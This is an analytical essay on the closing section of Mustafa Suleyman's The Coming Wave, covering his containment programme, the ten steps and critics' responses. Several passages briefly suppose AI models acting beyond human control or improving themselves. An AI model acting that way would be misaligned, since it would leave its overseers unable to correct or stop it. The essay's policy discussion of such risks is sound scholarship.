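# "Life After the Anthropocene": the closing vision of Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave

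## The book's dilemma and the future its closing section describes

"Life After the Anthropocene" is the short section that closes the main text of *The Coming Wave* (2023), by Mustafa Suleyman with Michael Bhaskar. The book is about artificial intelligence (AI), engineered biology, and whether societies can keep control of them. The closing section describes a future in which people live well alongside these technologies, on terms they have chosen democratically. The 280 or so pages before it are mostly much darker. In them, Suleyman argues that the same technologies push the world towards mass harm or oppressive surveillance, and that any good future lies on a narrow path between the two.

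Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. He later worked on AI products and policy at Google, and he was running a second start-up, Inflection AI, when the book came out. He now heads Microsoft AI. His co-author, Bhaskar, is a British writer and publisher who was a consultant writer in residence at DeepMind from 2017 to 2019, according to the Next Big Idea Club. The book is written in Suleyman's voice, and he admits in Chapter 1 that he is biased about whether the technology matters because he has spent his career building it. Crown published the American hardback with the subtitle *Technology, Power, and the Twenty-First Century's Greatest Dilemma*. The 2025 paperback is subtitled *AI, Power and Our Future* and has a new afterword.

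The argument has four parts. Part I is a history of how technologies spread, usually despite efforts to stop them. In Part II Suleyman describes AI and synthetic biology (the design of new organisms or redesign of existing ones) and the pressures that drive them: rivalry between states, money, and a research culture of sharing results. Part III is about the nation-state, which he considers the main means of controlling technology but expects the new technologies to weaken. In Part IV he proposes ten steps as remedies, ranging from technical safety work to treaties and public movements.

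Suleyman titles Chapter 1 "Containment Is Not Possible" and Chapter 13 "Containment Must Be Possible". The "must" expresses a need, since even in Chapter 13 he holds that containing the coming wave is not possible "in our current world". His ten steps are therefore a proposal for changing the world until containment is possible.

### Containment, the dilemma and the narrow path

Suleyman uses "wave" to mean the worldwide spread of a generation of technology built around a new general-purpose technology, one that makes many other inventions possible, as steam power and electricity did. The coming wave is now forming around AI and synthetic biology. He thinks four features make it harder to control than earlier waves: small groups can use it to do disproportionate damage, it improves very fast, it has uses in almost every field, and it increasingly acts without a person directing each step.

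Suleyman defines containment broadly, and more strongly in some passages than in others. In the glossary it is the ability to "monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". An extract from the book on his website, *Technology's unintended consequences require a "containment" solution. But how?* (2023), extends that ability to every stage of development and deployment, and in some circumstances to preventing a technology from spreading at all. Chapter 13 uses a weaker sense, in which containment is mostly a set of guardrails and a contained technology is one whose ways of failing people know about, manage and mitigate. Readers who rely on the glossary will expect a way to shut a technology down, but by Chapter 13's standard civil aviation might already count as contained, since crashes have become rare and the industry understands why they happen.

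Suleyman argues that containment is hard because inventors lose control of an invention once other people can copy and adapt it. Edison meant the phonograph to record people's thoughts for posterity and to help the blind, and he was horrified that most buyers wanted music. The makers of refrigerators did not intend to open a hole in the ozone layer. Suleyman also claims that the more powerful a technology is, the more deeply it becomes part of ordinary life, so its problems grow along with its capabilities. He calls this combination of easy spread and unpredictable effects "the containment problem".

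On the first side of the dilemma, the new technologies spread freely, and the results Suleyman lists include AI-assisted cyberattacks, automated wars and engineered pandemics. His most vivid case comes from a seminar he attended shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic. A professor explained that DNA synthesisers, machines that print strands of DNA to order, now cost a few tens of thousands of dollars and fit on a bench in a garage. The professor then told the room that a single person probably already had the capacity to kill a billion people. This is thin evidence, since it is one unnamed speaker's estimate recalled some years later. But Suleyman's argument does not depend on the estimate being right, because he allows that each disaster on his list may be unlikely and argues that even a slim chance of harm on that scale calls for urgent action.

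If governments do act, their surest way to stop a lone person from misusing a cheap and powerful tool is to watch everyone. Suleyman expects some states to slide towards such surveillance, using the worst possible outcomes to justify it. This is what he means by dystopia. Dystopia can also follow a catastrophe. Chapter 12 describes a downward spiral in which each failure of technology brings calls for more control, and that control weakens checks and balances, which allows further intervention. Suleyman suggests that some people might find dystopia a relief after a cataclysm.

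Suleyman rejects halting technological development on two grounds. He thinks that no state or company will give up such valuable technology on its own, and that a society that stops inventing loses the capacity to solve its problems and eventually collapses. He supports the second point with forecasts of shrinking populations and strained resources, including a 500 per cent rise in demand for lithium, cobalt and graphite by 2030. He also guesses that merely standing still would take a two- to threefold rise in productivity. He concedes that some people might call stagnation a third pole and the whole predicament a trilemma. The glossary instead includes stagnation in the dilemma, which it defines as the growing likelihood that new technologies "and even their absence" will lead to catastrophe, dystopia or both.

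The first ground, which is about incentives, is hard to dismiss. The second proves less than Suleyman wants it to. A society that gave up all new technology might well stagnate, but one that gave up or postponed a single line of AI research, while continuing to develop vaccines and batteries, would not necessarily do so.

Suleyman uses "the narrow path" to mean a balance between openness and closure that avoids both bad outcomes. He warns in Chapter 1 that the chance of achieving this balance shrinks as the technology becomes cheaper, more powerful and more pervasive. Falling prices let more people use it, and its growing power lets each of them do more damage, so a level of openness that was safe one year may not be safe a few years later. The controls needed to compensate also have to become more intrusive.

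The path also has no end. At the close of Chapter 14 Suleyman writes that people must walk it "forever from here on out", and that one misstep is enough to fall. He gives no figures for this risk in Chapter 1, but if the chance of a fatal misstep were a steady 1 per cent a year, the chance of staying on the path for a century would be 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. Over three centuries it would be about 5 per cent. The yearly risk therefore has to keep falling for the good future to last, but in Chapter 1 Suleyman describes risks that accumulate.

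Suleyman expects people to resist all this, and he calls the resistance pessimism aversion, the tendency, strongest among elites, to dismiss accounts of the future that seem too dark. He once ended a presentation to a dozen technology leaders with a still from *The Simpsons* in which the townspeople carry clubs and torches, told his audience that the pitchforks were coming for them, and met blank stares. After the seminar on pathogens, the participants, Suleyman included, went out for dinner and chatted as usual. The concept is useful, but an author can also use it to treat disagreement as a symptom of aversion. Suleyman does at least set out the objections (that change is gradual, that institutions are robust, that doomsayers have usually been wrong) and writes that he would like nothing more than to be "proven wrong".

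### The closing section

In the American paperback, "Life After the Anthropocene" runs from page 281 to page 286, between the ten steps and the later afterword. It fills at most six pages, compared with about forty for the steps. Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs call it an epilogue and quote its central passage in *AI's Wave* (2024), a review for the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*. This account relies on their quotation and on a few neighbouring lines that Principus, a Slovenian website, reproduces under the section's heading.

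The forecast that precedes the vision explains the title "Life After the Anthropocene". The Anthropocene is a proposed geological epoch in which human activity is the main force shaping the planet. *Deep Time and Geological Posthumanism* (Herbrechter, 2025) credits the term to Crutzen and Stoermer, writing in 2000. Suleyman and Bhaskar connect it to AI by suggesting that human beings may eventually no longer be "the primary planetary drivers". They then predict an epoch in which most of a person's daily interactions will be with AIs rather than other people. "After the Anthropocene" therefore means after the period when humans were the chief cause of what happens on Earth.

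The phrase "Life After the Anthropocene" could suggest something grimmer. Herbrechter discusses a well-known strand of writing about a planet without people, including Alan Weisman's *The World Without Us* (2007) and the television series *Life After People*. Suleyman's title sounds like theirs, but the people in his future are alive and, if things go well, flourishing. He also takes very little from the geological idea, since the link he draws concerns who or what drives events, not climate, extinction or the rock record. Discussion of the Anthropocene can also include suspicion of his own industry. In *The End of Man*, Zylinska is critical of how people now treat the Anthropocene as a defining concept of the times, and is also suspicious of technocratic promises from Silicon Valley.

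Suleyman then complains, in the passage that Mitcham and Fuchs quote, that too many visions of the future "start with what technology can or might do ...". He wants people to start with the life they would like to lead and then ask what technology could add to it. In a line that readers have posted on Goodreads' *The Coming Wave Quotes* page, he makes the same point more bluntly, writing that technology is central to how the future will unfold but "is not the point of the future". The complaint is fair, and it applies to much of *The Coming Wave*. Part II begins with what AI and synthetic biology can do, Part III works out what they will do to states, and the forecast about daily life with AIs also starts from the technology.

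The vision itself takes up two or three sentences. Technology should "amplify the best of us", open new routes to creativity and cooperation, and fit naturally into people's lives and closest relationships. It should make them happier and healthier and complement human effort, but "always on our terms, democratically decided, publicly debated, with benefits widely distributed". Mitcham and Fuchs find this bland, but it contains two different kinds of demand. Happiness and health are results, which a benevolent company or a competent dictator might in principle deliver. The last clause is about procedure, and it rules out both. A population made healthy and content by AI without having a say would not have reached the future Suleyman describes.

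Suleyman also shifts his verbs from prediction to prescription. He writes that the wave "is going to" change the world and that people "are going to" live among AIs, but that technology "should" make them happier. He doesn't predict in these lines that the good life will arrive, which is consistent with his view in the book that it may not.

The prediction and the prescription are in tension in at least two places. If most of a person's daily conversations are with machines, it is not obvious how technology will also support that person's closest relationships. It is also unclear in what sense everything still happens on humans' terms if they are no longer the main drivers of events, especially since the website for Suleyman and Bhaskar's book says AIs will operate businesses and run core government services. The prediction and the prescription can be reconciled, because people might direct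 AI as a minister directs a department while doing very little of its work. But a minister can read the files, overrule the officials and dismiss them, and people would need similar powers over AI. Those powers are more or less what Suleyman means by containment, so the vision assumes that his programme has succeeded.

These lines give no date for the good society they describe, although in Chapter 1 Suleyman expects AI to reach human-level performance across a very wide range of tasks within three years (by about 2026, counting from 2023). They also don't name an institution. "Democratically decided" could refer to national parliaments, though a parliament has little hold over a system that a foreign company runs from abroad, or it could refer to some international body. In Chapter 14 Suleyman suggests citizens' assemblies and an international audit authority for AI, but he concedes that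 the "we" who might fix technology's problems does not yet function as a group, so it is also unclear who "our" refers to in "our terms".

Suleyman also doesn't discuss in these lines whether the AIs themselves could have interests that deserve some weight. In the future he describes, they make up most of a person's daily company, yet he presents them only as technology, to be judged by what it does for humans. He also sets the question aside earlier in the book, where he treats debates about consciousness as a distraction from what the systems can do.

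Work and income are a larger omission, because "benefits widely distributed" depends on them. In Chapter 1 Suleyman argues that AI will replace "intellectual manual labor" over the next few decades, and he doubts that new jobs will make up for the old ones, since AI may be able to do most of those too. People who live by selling their labour would then need some other claim on what the machines produce. The quoted lines do not include one, but Suleyman considers some options in Chapter 14. He notes that the United States taxes labour at an average rate of 25 per cent and equipment and software at only 5 per cent, and he would shift the burden towards capital. He also suggests a public dividend, paid from a fixed portion of the value of large companies, and mentions that others have often proposed universal basic income, a payment from the state to every citizen.

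## Suleyman's case that containment can lead to that future

Suleyman's case for containment begins with how technologies fail. In Chapter 1, Suleyman and Bhaskar separate ordinary breakdowns, in which an engine won't start or a bridge falls, from a wider failure, in which the machine works but damages lives or makes a society ungovernable. They argue that this wider failure depends on who governs a technology, who has power over it and how people use it, rather than on anything intrinsic to it. Engineers have become good at preventing ordinary breakdowns.

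If they are right, the spread of AI and synthetic biology doesn't by itself determine whether people reach the future described in the closing section. Inventors can't steer every later use of their work, but in an extract that Rowe published in *FROM THE PAGE* (2025), Suleyman says that choices made "at the source" still shape outcomes. He thinks no single constraint could be enough, but that many partial ones, layered from computer code out to international treaties, might together allow the useful applications and stop the worst. A society that managed this would get the medicines and the wealth, and it would keep the power to refuse, which is most of what "on our terms" means.

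### Why he rejects a halt and distrusts regulation alone

*Keeping AIs in Their Box*, a review in Diplomatic Courier, summarizes Suleyman's view that societies can halt progress, let it run, or contain it. He rules out a halt partly because he believes, from his reading of history, that nobody will give up such valuable technology alone. Gutenberg had the only printing press in Europe in the 1440s, and fifty years later there were about 1,000, as Suleyman recounts in *Containment for AI* (2024). Carl Benz sold 69 cars in eight years, and a little over a century later the world had more than two billion internal combustion engines. Rulers who resisted new technology delayed it but never stopped it. P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment*, a summary of the book's proposals, lists such attempts, including efforts against the printing press and the crossbow and the Tokugawa shogunate's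 resistance to foreign technology in seventeenth-century Japan.

This history also counts against containment, unless containment is milder than a ban. In the 2024 essay, Suleyman does describe something milder. He wants "not to stop the technology but keep it safe and controlled", and he would seal away only extreme cases such as rogue malware or an engineered pathogen. The failure of a ban on printing is little evidence that licences and safety tests would fail, because they let a technology spread while limiting what people do with it. But defending containment this way means giving up part of the book's glossary definition, under which a society could close a technology down if necessary.

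Licences and safety tests are forms of regulation, and regulators already manage cars, planes and medicines. Suleyman, in *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (2023), agrees that regulation is essential but doubts that it is enough, because regulators prepare for what they can anticipate and AI changes too quickly for them. The European Union proposed its AI Act in 2021 and was still legislating when he wrote, although ChatGPT had come out in the meantime. Critics attacked the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

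The slowness of regulation is the weaker half of Suleyman's case, though. A drug regulator can tighten its requirements without a new statute, and an AI regulator could do the same. Rivalry between states is harder to solve by law, because states want both to restrain these technologies and to own them. Suleyman's example is China, whose draft rules for language models went far beyond anything in the West. He reports that Western defence and policy insiders are adamant that China accepts no meaningful limits where national security is at stake. Their account comes from China's rivals, but other states have the same incentive. Suleyman adds that regulation does nothing to stop accidents or determined criminals.

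### The ten steps

Suleyman pictures the steps as concentric circles, with a few engineers at the centre and whole populations at the edge. Each step supports part of the closing section, although the matching of steps to phrases below is this report's interpretation, not his.

Technical safety is at the centre of Suleyman's case. He wants an "Apollo program" for AI safety and biosafety, a legal minimum share of companies' research budgets for safety, rigorous testing before release, and a fail-safe off switch. "Always on our terms" depends first on this step, since voters can't set terms for a system its own makers can't stop. He was fairly hopeful about the engineering in 2023. In 80,000 Hours' *Mustafa Suleyman getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, he told interviewer Rob Wiblin that larger language models had proved easier to align, or hold to the behaviour their makers intend,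 than people expected from the early ones. He also said that misalignment needed ten times as many researchers. He expected people's misuse of AI to be the nearer danger, with models acting beyond human control perhaps ten years away.

Audits come second, because safety measures are of little use if nobody can check them. Auditors would need access to the systems and the skill to examine them, and red teams (people who attack a system to find its faults) would look for failures under controlled conditions. The public debate in the closing section's vision depends on this information, because citizens can't usefully argue about systems if only the makers know what they can do. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Suleyman said the law should make companies declare the size of their latest models. He was less sure who should do the auditing. He worried that academics might take what they learned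 to a competitor, so he leaned towards commercial security testers, who have a business reason to keep secrets and could still state publicly whether a company had complied.

Suleyman hopes to gain time for debate by using the choke points of the supply chain. Nvidia, TSMC and ASML dominate the supply of advanced chips and the machines for making them, and six companies dominate cloud computing. Governments that restrict sales at these points can slow development elsewhere, which gives democracies a chance to decide before companies do. His own estimate of the effect of the 2022 American chip controls suggests that the delay can be modest. He reckoned that the weaker chip still on sale to China slowed training there by 30 to 50 per cent, and that Chinese companies had made up for it by buying more chips. He expected that losing access to the next generation of chips would hurt them much more,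 and that China would retaliate.

In the fourth step Suleyman asks critics to become makers. He told Wiblin that people who don't work with the latest systems will always be a couple of years behind on safety. In the closing section he wants to start from the life people want and only then ask what technology can add, which depends on some of the designers sharing that aim. The step also justifies his own career. While he was calling for ways to slow down, his company Inflection was training models that he said were larger than GPT-4. He argued that rivals would build such models whether or not he took part.

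The fifth step is to create companies whose legal structure ties profit to a social purpose, so that "benefits widely distributed" doesn't depend on shareholders' generosity. Suleyman has tried this himself. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders made an ethics and safety board a condition of the sale. They later tried to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company", with a legal duty to consider everyone with a stake in its decisions. Google also set up an outside ethics board after two years of work. The board had nine members, had no legal power to block anything, and saw only the information that the company chose to share. Campaigners objected to one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over past remarks about gay and transgender people, and the board collapsed within a week. Alphabet, Google's parent company, then grew wary of the plan for a global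 interest company.

When Wiblin asked what AI companies could realistically do to get more input from society, Suleyman replied, "I'm really stuck." A dispute over one of nine advisers was enough to end the arrangement. That also casts doubt on "democratically decided", because in the closing section Suleyman calls for whole publics to take part.

Suleyman's sixth step is for governments to build technology themselves, hire people who understand it, set standards and keep records of the harm it does. He also proposes a large retraining programme for people whose jobs disappear. According to Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), he was trying to persuade Washington and Silicon Valley that the state should license powerful AI systems. The democratic decision and the wide distribution of benefits both depend on this step, because only governments can enforce the decision and raise the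 taxes to pay for the distribution.

A government can license only what happens within its reach, so Suleyman's seventh step is treaties. He wants his generation's equivalent of the nuclear treaty, with an international AI Audit Authority to monitor developments. Treaties would widen the "our" in "our terms" beyond one country. He acknowledges that the nuclear precedent is mixed. In the 2024 essay he writes that nuclear weapons "have never been truly contained", and he cites the thousands of warheads still deployed and a long record of accidents and near misses. In a passage that the P2P Foundation reproduces, he also says that stopping proliferation will mean "real censorship", possibly well beyond national borders, and admits that he isn't always sure where the right balance lies. People censored by another country would have reason to doubt that "our terms" included theirs.

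The eighth step is a culture in which developers admit failures quickly so that others can fix them. In the interview, Suleyman suggested that people who find security flaws should report them to the companies confidentially, about 60 days before making them public. The delay matters because he also wants less openness about dangerous capabilities, and a full public account of a failure can show people how to exploit it. In the long run, the promise of happier and healthier lives depends on admitting failures, since no designer will foresee every fault.

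Suleyman's ninth step is popular movements, his answer to the missing "we". Mitcham and Fuchs, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, quote his proposal: "let's build one." He told Heuer, in *AI and society* (2024), that companies and governments took climate change seriously only once ordinary people made it a priority, and that containment will work only when everyone gets involved. No programme could involve literally everyone, but broad public pressure would be enough to give people real influence over what is "publicly debated".

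The tenth step is to make the other nine work together. Suleyman takes as his model the work of Kevin Esvelt, a biosecurity researcher at the MIT Media Lab, who would contain biological risks through delay, detection and defence. Delay achieves little unless someone uses the time to build a defence, and detection achieves little if nobody has the authority to act on it. The whole vision depends on this step, because a society could hold good public debates about systems that nobody knows how to control.

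### The DNA synthesiser

The benchtop synthesiser from Chapter 1 is a good test of whether the steps can separate good uses from bad. In the book, a professor warns that anyone with graduate training in biology, or enough enthusiasm for learning online, could use one. His listeners protest that surely someone could lock down the databases or secure the hardware. Suleyman presents their reaction as a case of pessimism aversion, but his ten steps are largely a plan for putting such safeguards in place. In Chapter 14 he supports SecureDNA, a project to connect every synthesiser to a central encrypted system that checks for dangerous sequences.

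The rest of this example is an illustration that doesn't come from the book. Suppose a hospital wants to print DNA for a diagnostic test. Under the technical safety step, the machine checks the requested sequence against a database of known dangers, finds no match and prints it. The machine refuses requests for part of a dangerous virus. Auditors place test orders to see whether the check works. The suppliers of the machine's chemicals act as a choke point by selling only to registered owners. Biosecurity specialists who once criticised the manufacturer now work there and design the check so that an owner can't switch it off.

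The manufacturer will lose customers if a rival sells a machine without screening, so it needs owners who will tolerate lower profits and, before long, a government that makes screening a condition of every licence. It also needs a treaty to stop buyers from ordering unscreened machines from abroad. When a dangerous sequence gets through, a culture of openness leads to a confidential report and an update to every database. Patients' groups and other movements press for quick access to the machines, and they object if officials start using the screening records to monitor biologists in general. Screening, licences and the treaty do most to block dangerous sequences, while the other steps keep those three from being misused or falling out of date.

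Several imperfect barriers can be worth having. In a hypothetical case where an attacker has to get past three checks, and each misses one attempt in ten independently of the others, only one attempt in a thousand succeeds. But if all three checks rely on the same incomplete database, a sequence missing from it passes all of them, and the extra checks add nothing. Coherent containment therefore requires measures that work together but fail independently, which is harder to arrange than uniformity.

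The synthesiser is also one of the easier technologies to contain. Suleyman lists questions for judging how containable a technology is, such as whether it is physical or mostly software, whether its price is falling and whether it can act without oversight. The synthesiser is cheap and lets one person do great damage, but it is a physical object with a manufacturer, and it needs supplies and a human operator. By contrast, once a developer publishes an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy them. Someone compared preventing such releases to stopping the rain by catching it in your hands, and Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that the comparison was "absolutely spot on" and the task "insanely hard", though he still thought people had to discuss it.

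### From a need to a possibility

The "must" in "Containment Must Be Possible" expresses a need for containment but doesn't show that it is achievable. The evidence for that has to come from the ten steps, and it is stronger for some than for others. Some steps extend what people were already doing: the United States had restricted chip exports, security firms were testing software for a living, and seven AI companies had signed voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023. For companies with a purpose beyond profit, Suleyman's main evidence is his own failed attempt to create one. For treaties, it is the nuclear record, which he calls a "very partial and uneasy exception" to the rule that technologies spread.

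His case also requires the steps to work together in rival countries while the incentives that make a halt hopeless still apply. If no state will give up AI, it is unclear why one would accept a treaty that limits it. The best reply is that a state gives up less by accepting limits than by abstaining. It can forgo engineered pathogens and keep its medical research, and it has good reason to, since a pandemic would also reach its own people. But Suleyman himself writes that chemical weapons offer few advantages and many drawbacks, whereas getting ahead in AI or biotechnology brings enormous economic and military gains, so "saying no is consequently harder". The steps are therefore less convincing for capabilities that every government wants to have first than for dangers that nobody wants.

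Suleyman concedes much of this. In Chapter 1, he and Bhaskar write that nobody yet has a plan for controlling the coming wave, and they call their own ten steps "an outline plan". He told Heuer that containment "looks almost impossible in many respects", and he ends the 2024 essay by calling it a first step and not a final answer. These concessions leave the claim that nobody has shown containment to be impossible, that there are sensible places to start, and that the stakes justify the attempt. This is easier to defend than the chapter title, but it doesn't establish that the attempt will probably work.

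Even successful containment would have to be kept up indefinitely, because the narrow path has no end. The following figures are an illustration and not Suleyman's. A steady 1 per cent yearly risk of failure leaves a society about a 60 per cent chance of lasting 50 years. Raising that chance to 90 per cent would require cutting the yearly risk to about 0.2 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century would require about 0.1 per cent.

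If the yearly risk of failure keeps falling, containment may never fail. If the risk started at 1 per cent a year and halved every decade, the chance of ever failing would be only about 18 per cent. If it doubled every decade instead, the chance of containment lasting even 50 years would be about 4 per cent. So the direction of the risk matters more than its starting level, and Suleyman gives reasons to expect either. In Chapter 1 the risks accumulate. But Heuer's list of the ten measures gives the last one as "a new, somewhat stable equilibrium", where the book has coherence. The danger might well decline in such an equilibrium. Suleyman has since written, in a line quoted in Buteau's *Lessons from Mustafa Suleyman*, that people will have to contain self-improving AI "constantly, in perpetuity". To do that, they would have to keep strengthening their safeguards at least as fast as the technology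 improves.

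## What critics say about the vision and the programme

Few reviewers discuss "Life After the Anthropocene" itself. Most argue about the ten steps and the size of the danger, which makes sense because the vision depends on the programme. Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs are almost the only critics of the closing section.

### The closing section

Mitcham and Fuchs write in Issues in Science and Technology that the passage about technology making people happier and healthier "sounds like the kind of bland cliché that ChatGPT would write".

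Suleyman and Bhaskar open the book with a short prologue on what the coming wave means for humanity, then reveal that an AI wrote it. Its promises of cures for diseases, new forms of art and a healthier, more sustainable world resemble those in the closing section. But it includes nothing about who should make the decisions or get the benefits, so the charge of cliché fits Suleyman's lines about happiness and creativity better than it fits his last clause, on democratic decisions and shared benefits.

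Jahangir (2024), in *Book review*, published in an economics education journal, takes that last clause to be the argument of the whole book. This reading is generous because the clause comes on page 285, after hundreds of pages mostly about control. Peter Khooshabeh, a cognitive scientist at the US Army Research Laboratory, and Colonel Robert Underwood complain in their *Joint Force Quarterly* review (2025) that Suleyman "stops short of a more hopeful, and more explicit, vision". They would like a future that respects rights, avoids suffering and fosters beauty. They don't discuss the closing section, whose central lines offer happiness, health and creativity but don't mention rights.

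Mitcham and Fuchs's more serious objection is about who would create this future. They point out that Suleyman's "we" sometimes means him and his co-author, and at other times AI researchers and entrepreneurs, scientists and engineers in general, the West, or all of humanity. These groups have different powers, so a sentence about what "we" must do may be practical advice for one group and useless to another. Engineers can build an off switch but can't sign a treaty, and Western governments can restrict chip sales but can't speak for India.

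Suleyman concedes the point and answers it with popular movements, so the programme relies on a public that doesn't yet exist. Nathan Gardels, the editor of *Noema*, admires the book but makes the difficulty look worse. In *Containing AI In Open Societies*, he argues that digital media carry information from one private space to another without creating a shared public sphere, so citizens have nowhere to deliberate together. He concludes that repairing democratic institutions must come first. Suleyman's movements and citizens' assemblies would help, but Suleyman treats them as parts of the programme, while Gardels would make them a precondition. If Gardels is right, people need good public debate now to reach a future that is "publicly debated".

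Khooshabeh and Underwood think Suleyman's "we" is too national. They argue that cheap AI will give power to almost anyone, so no state can reasonably expect to contain it alone. States would have to cooperate, which would mean giving up some sovereignty, whether through a world government or something much milder. Suleyman's treaties and audit authority would provide some of this cooperation. Khooshabeh and Underwood believe that a careful reader will find their conclusion implicit in the book, and they recommend the book to the American armed forces.

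Mitcham and Fuchs also ask whether Suleyman is guilty of the pessimism aversion he warns against. They doubt that the European Union or the United States could serve as a model for the world, or that any conceivable body could detect and prevent dangerous AI development everywhere. Suleyman's best defence is that, by their own estimate, three-quarters of the book argues that containment is not possible. Someone who avoids pessimism doesn't usually make a pessimistic case at such length. Better evidence for their charge is a sentence that Peter McCluskey quotes in *Book review* (2023), posted on the forum LessWrong and on his own blog. In it Suleyman concedes that there is "compelling evidence that containment is not possible" but says that he remains an optimist by temperament. Suleyman's psychology is no reason to expect containment either to succeed or to fail, and the question of who could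 enforce global rules would be just as hard if he were a pessimist.

### The moon and the ghetto

Mitcham and Fuchs find many of the programme's proposals "deeply naive and unrealistic", and their main example is the "Apollo program" for AI safety and biosafety. They cite the economist Richard R. Nelson's contrast between "the moon and the ghetto", or between landing a man on the moon and raising people out of poverty. Apollo had a clear goal, one agency in charge and an obvious test of success. People who want to end urban poverty disagree about its causes and about what would count as ending it, and each remedy changes how landlords, employers and voters behave. Planners call problems like urban poverty wicked. Mitcham and Fuchs think an international AI safety programme would be a wicked problem "of the highest order", even if it were funded.

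Nelson's contrast is a better objection to the ten steps as a whole than to the one step Mitcham and Fuchs picked. Suleyman compares only technical research to Apollo and leaves treaties, company law and public opinion to other steps. Some of that research has a clear test, since engineers can establish, for instance, whether a DNA synthesiser will print a known virus. Mitcham and Fuchs also concede that not all of the proposals are "so crazy", and they read recent efforts to regulate AI in the European Parliament and the US Congress as attempts at the sixth and seventh steps.

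McCluskey objects to the Apollo idea on technical grounds. He thinks a large project might suit interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, because researchers roughly agree on what they want from it, but they don't agree on how to tell an AI what goals to follow. The leading method when he wrote was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it towards the answers they prefer. McCluskey believes this is adequate only if alignment turns out to be fairly easy. A single project with official backing could settle on this method and discourage people from trying something safer.

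McCluskey's objection would be strong if Suleyman wanted one central laboratory. But he wants every company to spend a minimum share of its research budget on safety, which would spread the money across many teams. The name "Apollo" does suggest a central laboratory, so he could answer McCluskey by dropping the comparison.

### Waves, stirrups and capitalism

Other critics object to the way the book explains history. John Naughton, in the *Observer*, objected that wave metaphors imply technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society while society does little to shape technology. Mitcham and Fuchs expect that historians of technology would find Suleyman's wave metaphor simplistic. A wave arrives whatever the people on the beach decide, so the metaphor makes people's decisions about technology seem unimportant.

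Walden Bello, a retired professor and co-chair of the research group Focus on the Global South, makes the most detailed version of the objection in *AI Techno Determinism and Techno Pessimism*, published by Foreign Policy In Focus. Bello calls the book thoughtful and "quite compelling", but he thinks it treats technology as shaping society, with little influence in the other direction. His example is Suleyman's claim that the stirrup, by favouring mounted warriors, created the hierarchy of knights and peasants in feudal Europe.

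Some of the book's language supports Bello. In Chapter 1 Suleyman and Bhaskar write that almost every important technology follows a "seemingly immutable law" of getting cheaper and spreading, and they describe expansion as technology's "inherent nature". But in the same passage they attribute the spread to competition among inventors, academics, entrepreneurs and leaders, and people can change the incentives behind that competition. They also hold that the harm a technology does depends on who governs it. Overall, they seem to think that a technology's spread is close to inevitable but its consequences are not. The stirrup doesn't fit this view, because feudalism was a consequence of the stirrup rather than part of its spread.

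If the critics of determinism are right that societies shape technology more than Suleyman allows, his closing section becomes more plausible, because we have a better chance of living with AI "on our terms" than most of his book suggests. A strict determinist, though, would have no reason to propose ten steps.

Bello's larger complaint is that Suleyman neglects capitalism. Suleyman lists profit among the forces behind AI, but Bello finds the discussion superficial. He argues that large companies steer AI towards profitable uses, so necessary but unprofitable ones, such as health care, lag behind. He doubts that most people will share in the benefits while this continues, and he regards universal basic income as a way to pacify them. He thinks a post-capitalist society would still face risks from AI, but that controls on profit would make containment far easier. Bello also says that Suleyman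 offers no effective remedy for lost jobs. This claim overlooks the higher taxes on capital and the public dividend in Chapter 14, although Bello might well regard those as further ways to pacify people.

McCluskey thinks "benefits widely distributed" may require little more than ordinary taxation, rather than the change of economic system that Bello considers necessary. Suleyman warns that a jobs recession would wreck tax receipts just when people most needed welfare. McCluskey replies that many governments coped with sudden job losses at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, at least for a year. He sees a good chance that capital gains on shares in leading AI companies will make up for the lost taxes on wages, and doesn't see why governments would struggle to collect enough of the new wealth.

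### Endorsements and independent praise

Favourable opinions of the book are easy to find, partly because the publisher collected endorsements from about thirty people on a page of the book's website, *Praise for The Coming Wave*. They include Bill Gates, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The most relevant endorsement on containment comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who wrote *Human Compatible*, a book on controlling AI. He calls *The Coming Wave* a "practical and optimistic road map" for keeping power over entities more powerful than people. Russell's expertise gives his opinion some weight, but he doesn't say in his one-sentence endorsement which of the steps he thinks would work.

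Some endorsers were connected to the book. Reid Hoffman, who calls it the best analysis yet of what AI means for humanity, co-founded Inflection with Suleyman. Kevin Esvelt, who writes that "with every page turned, our odds improve", is the biologist on whose work Suleyman models his tenth step. Hoffman also had reservations that don't appear in his endorsement. In a passage reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Coming Wave*, he recalls telling Suleyman during the writing that a focus on risks might do more harm than good, because people might mistakenly panic.

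The press extracts on such pages are selective too. Kirkus Reviews gave the book a starred review, and the website quotes it as saying that Suleyman "states his case with clarity and authority". The website omits the word "Nonetheless" from the start of that sentence, along with the sentence before it, in which Kirkus says that Suleyman himself admits that any of his proposals would be extremely difficult to implement.

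The book also has independent support. Publishers Weekly (2023) called it a "shrewd debut" and a "sober take" on the dangers, though it found the account of DeepMind's achievements self-serving in places. Noah Giansiracusa, in a *Washington Post* review excerpted by Book Marks, praised the practical steps as "remarkably broad and balanced". Khansa Qureshi, in a 2023 review for the Centre for Aerospace & Security Studies in Islamabad, found the ten-part plan thorough but thought that everything depended on implementation.

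### Too weak, or too alarmed

McCluskey gave the book four stars, mainly because a reputable authority was telling ordinary readers that enormous changes were close. He was much less impressed by the remedies, and writes that he "can only guess" what Suleyman means by containment. He notes that the advice to avoid autonomy and recursive self-improvement (an AI speeding up its own progress by designing better AI) gets a single sentence. He wonders whether Suleyman considers such rules any more important than a ban on using AI for electioneering.

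The book does define containment, so the first complaint is a little unfair, but the glossary definition doesn't settle which developments a society should stop first. The word's history doesn't help either. The *Guardian*'s reviewer approached the book through George Kennan, the American diplomat whose Cold War policy of containment aimed to keep Soviet power from spreading. Suleyman and Bhaskar also draw on the Cold War, but Qureshi reports that they expect people to adopt the new technologies willingly, because these could help with disease, hunger and climate change. A government that contains AI therefore has to hold back something its own citizens want to buy, rather than a rival state.

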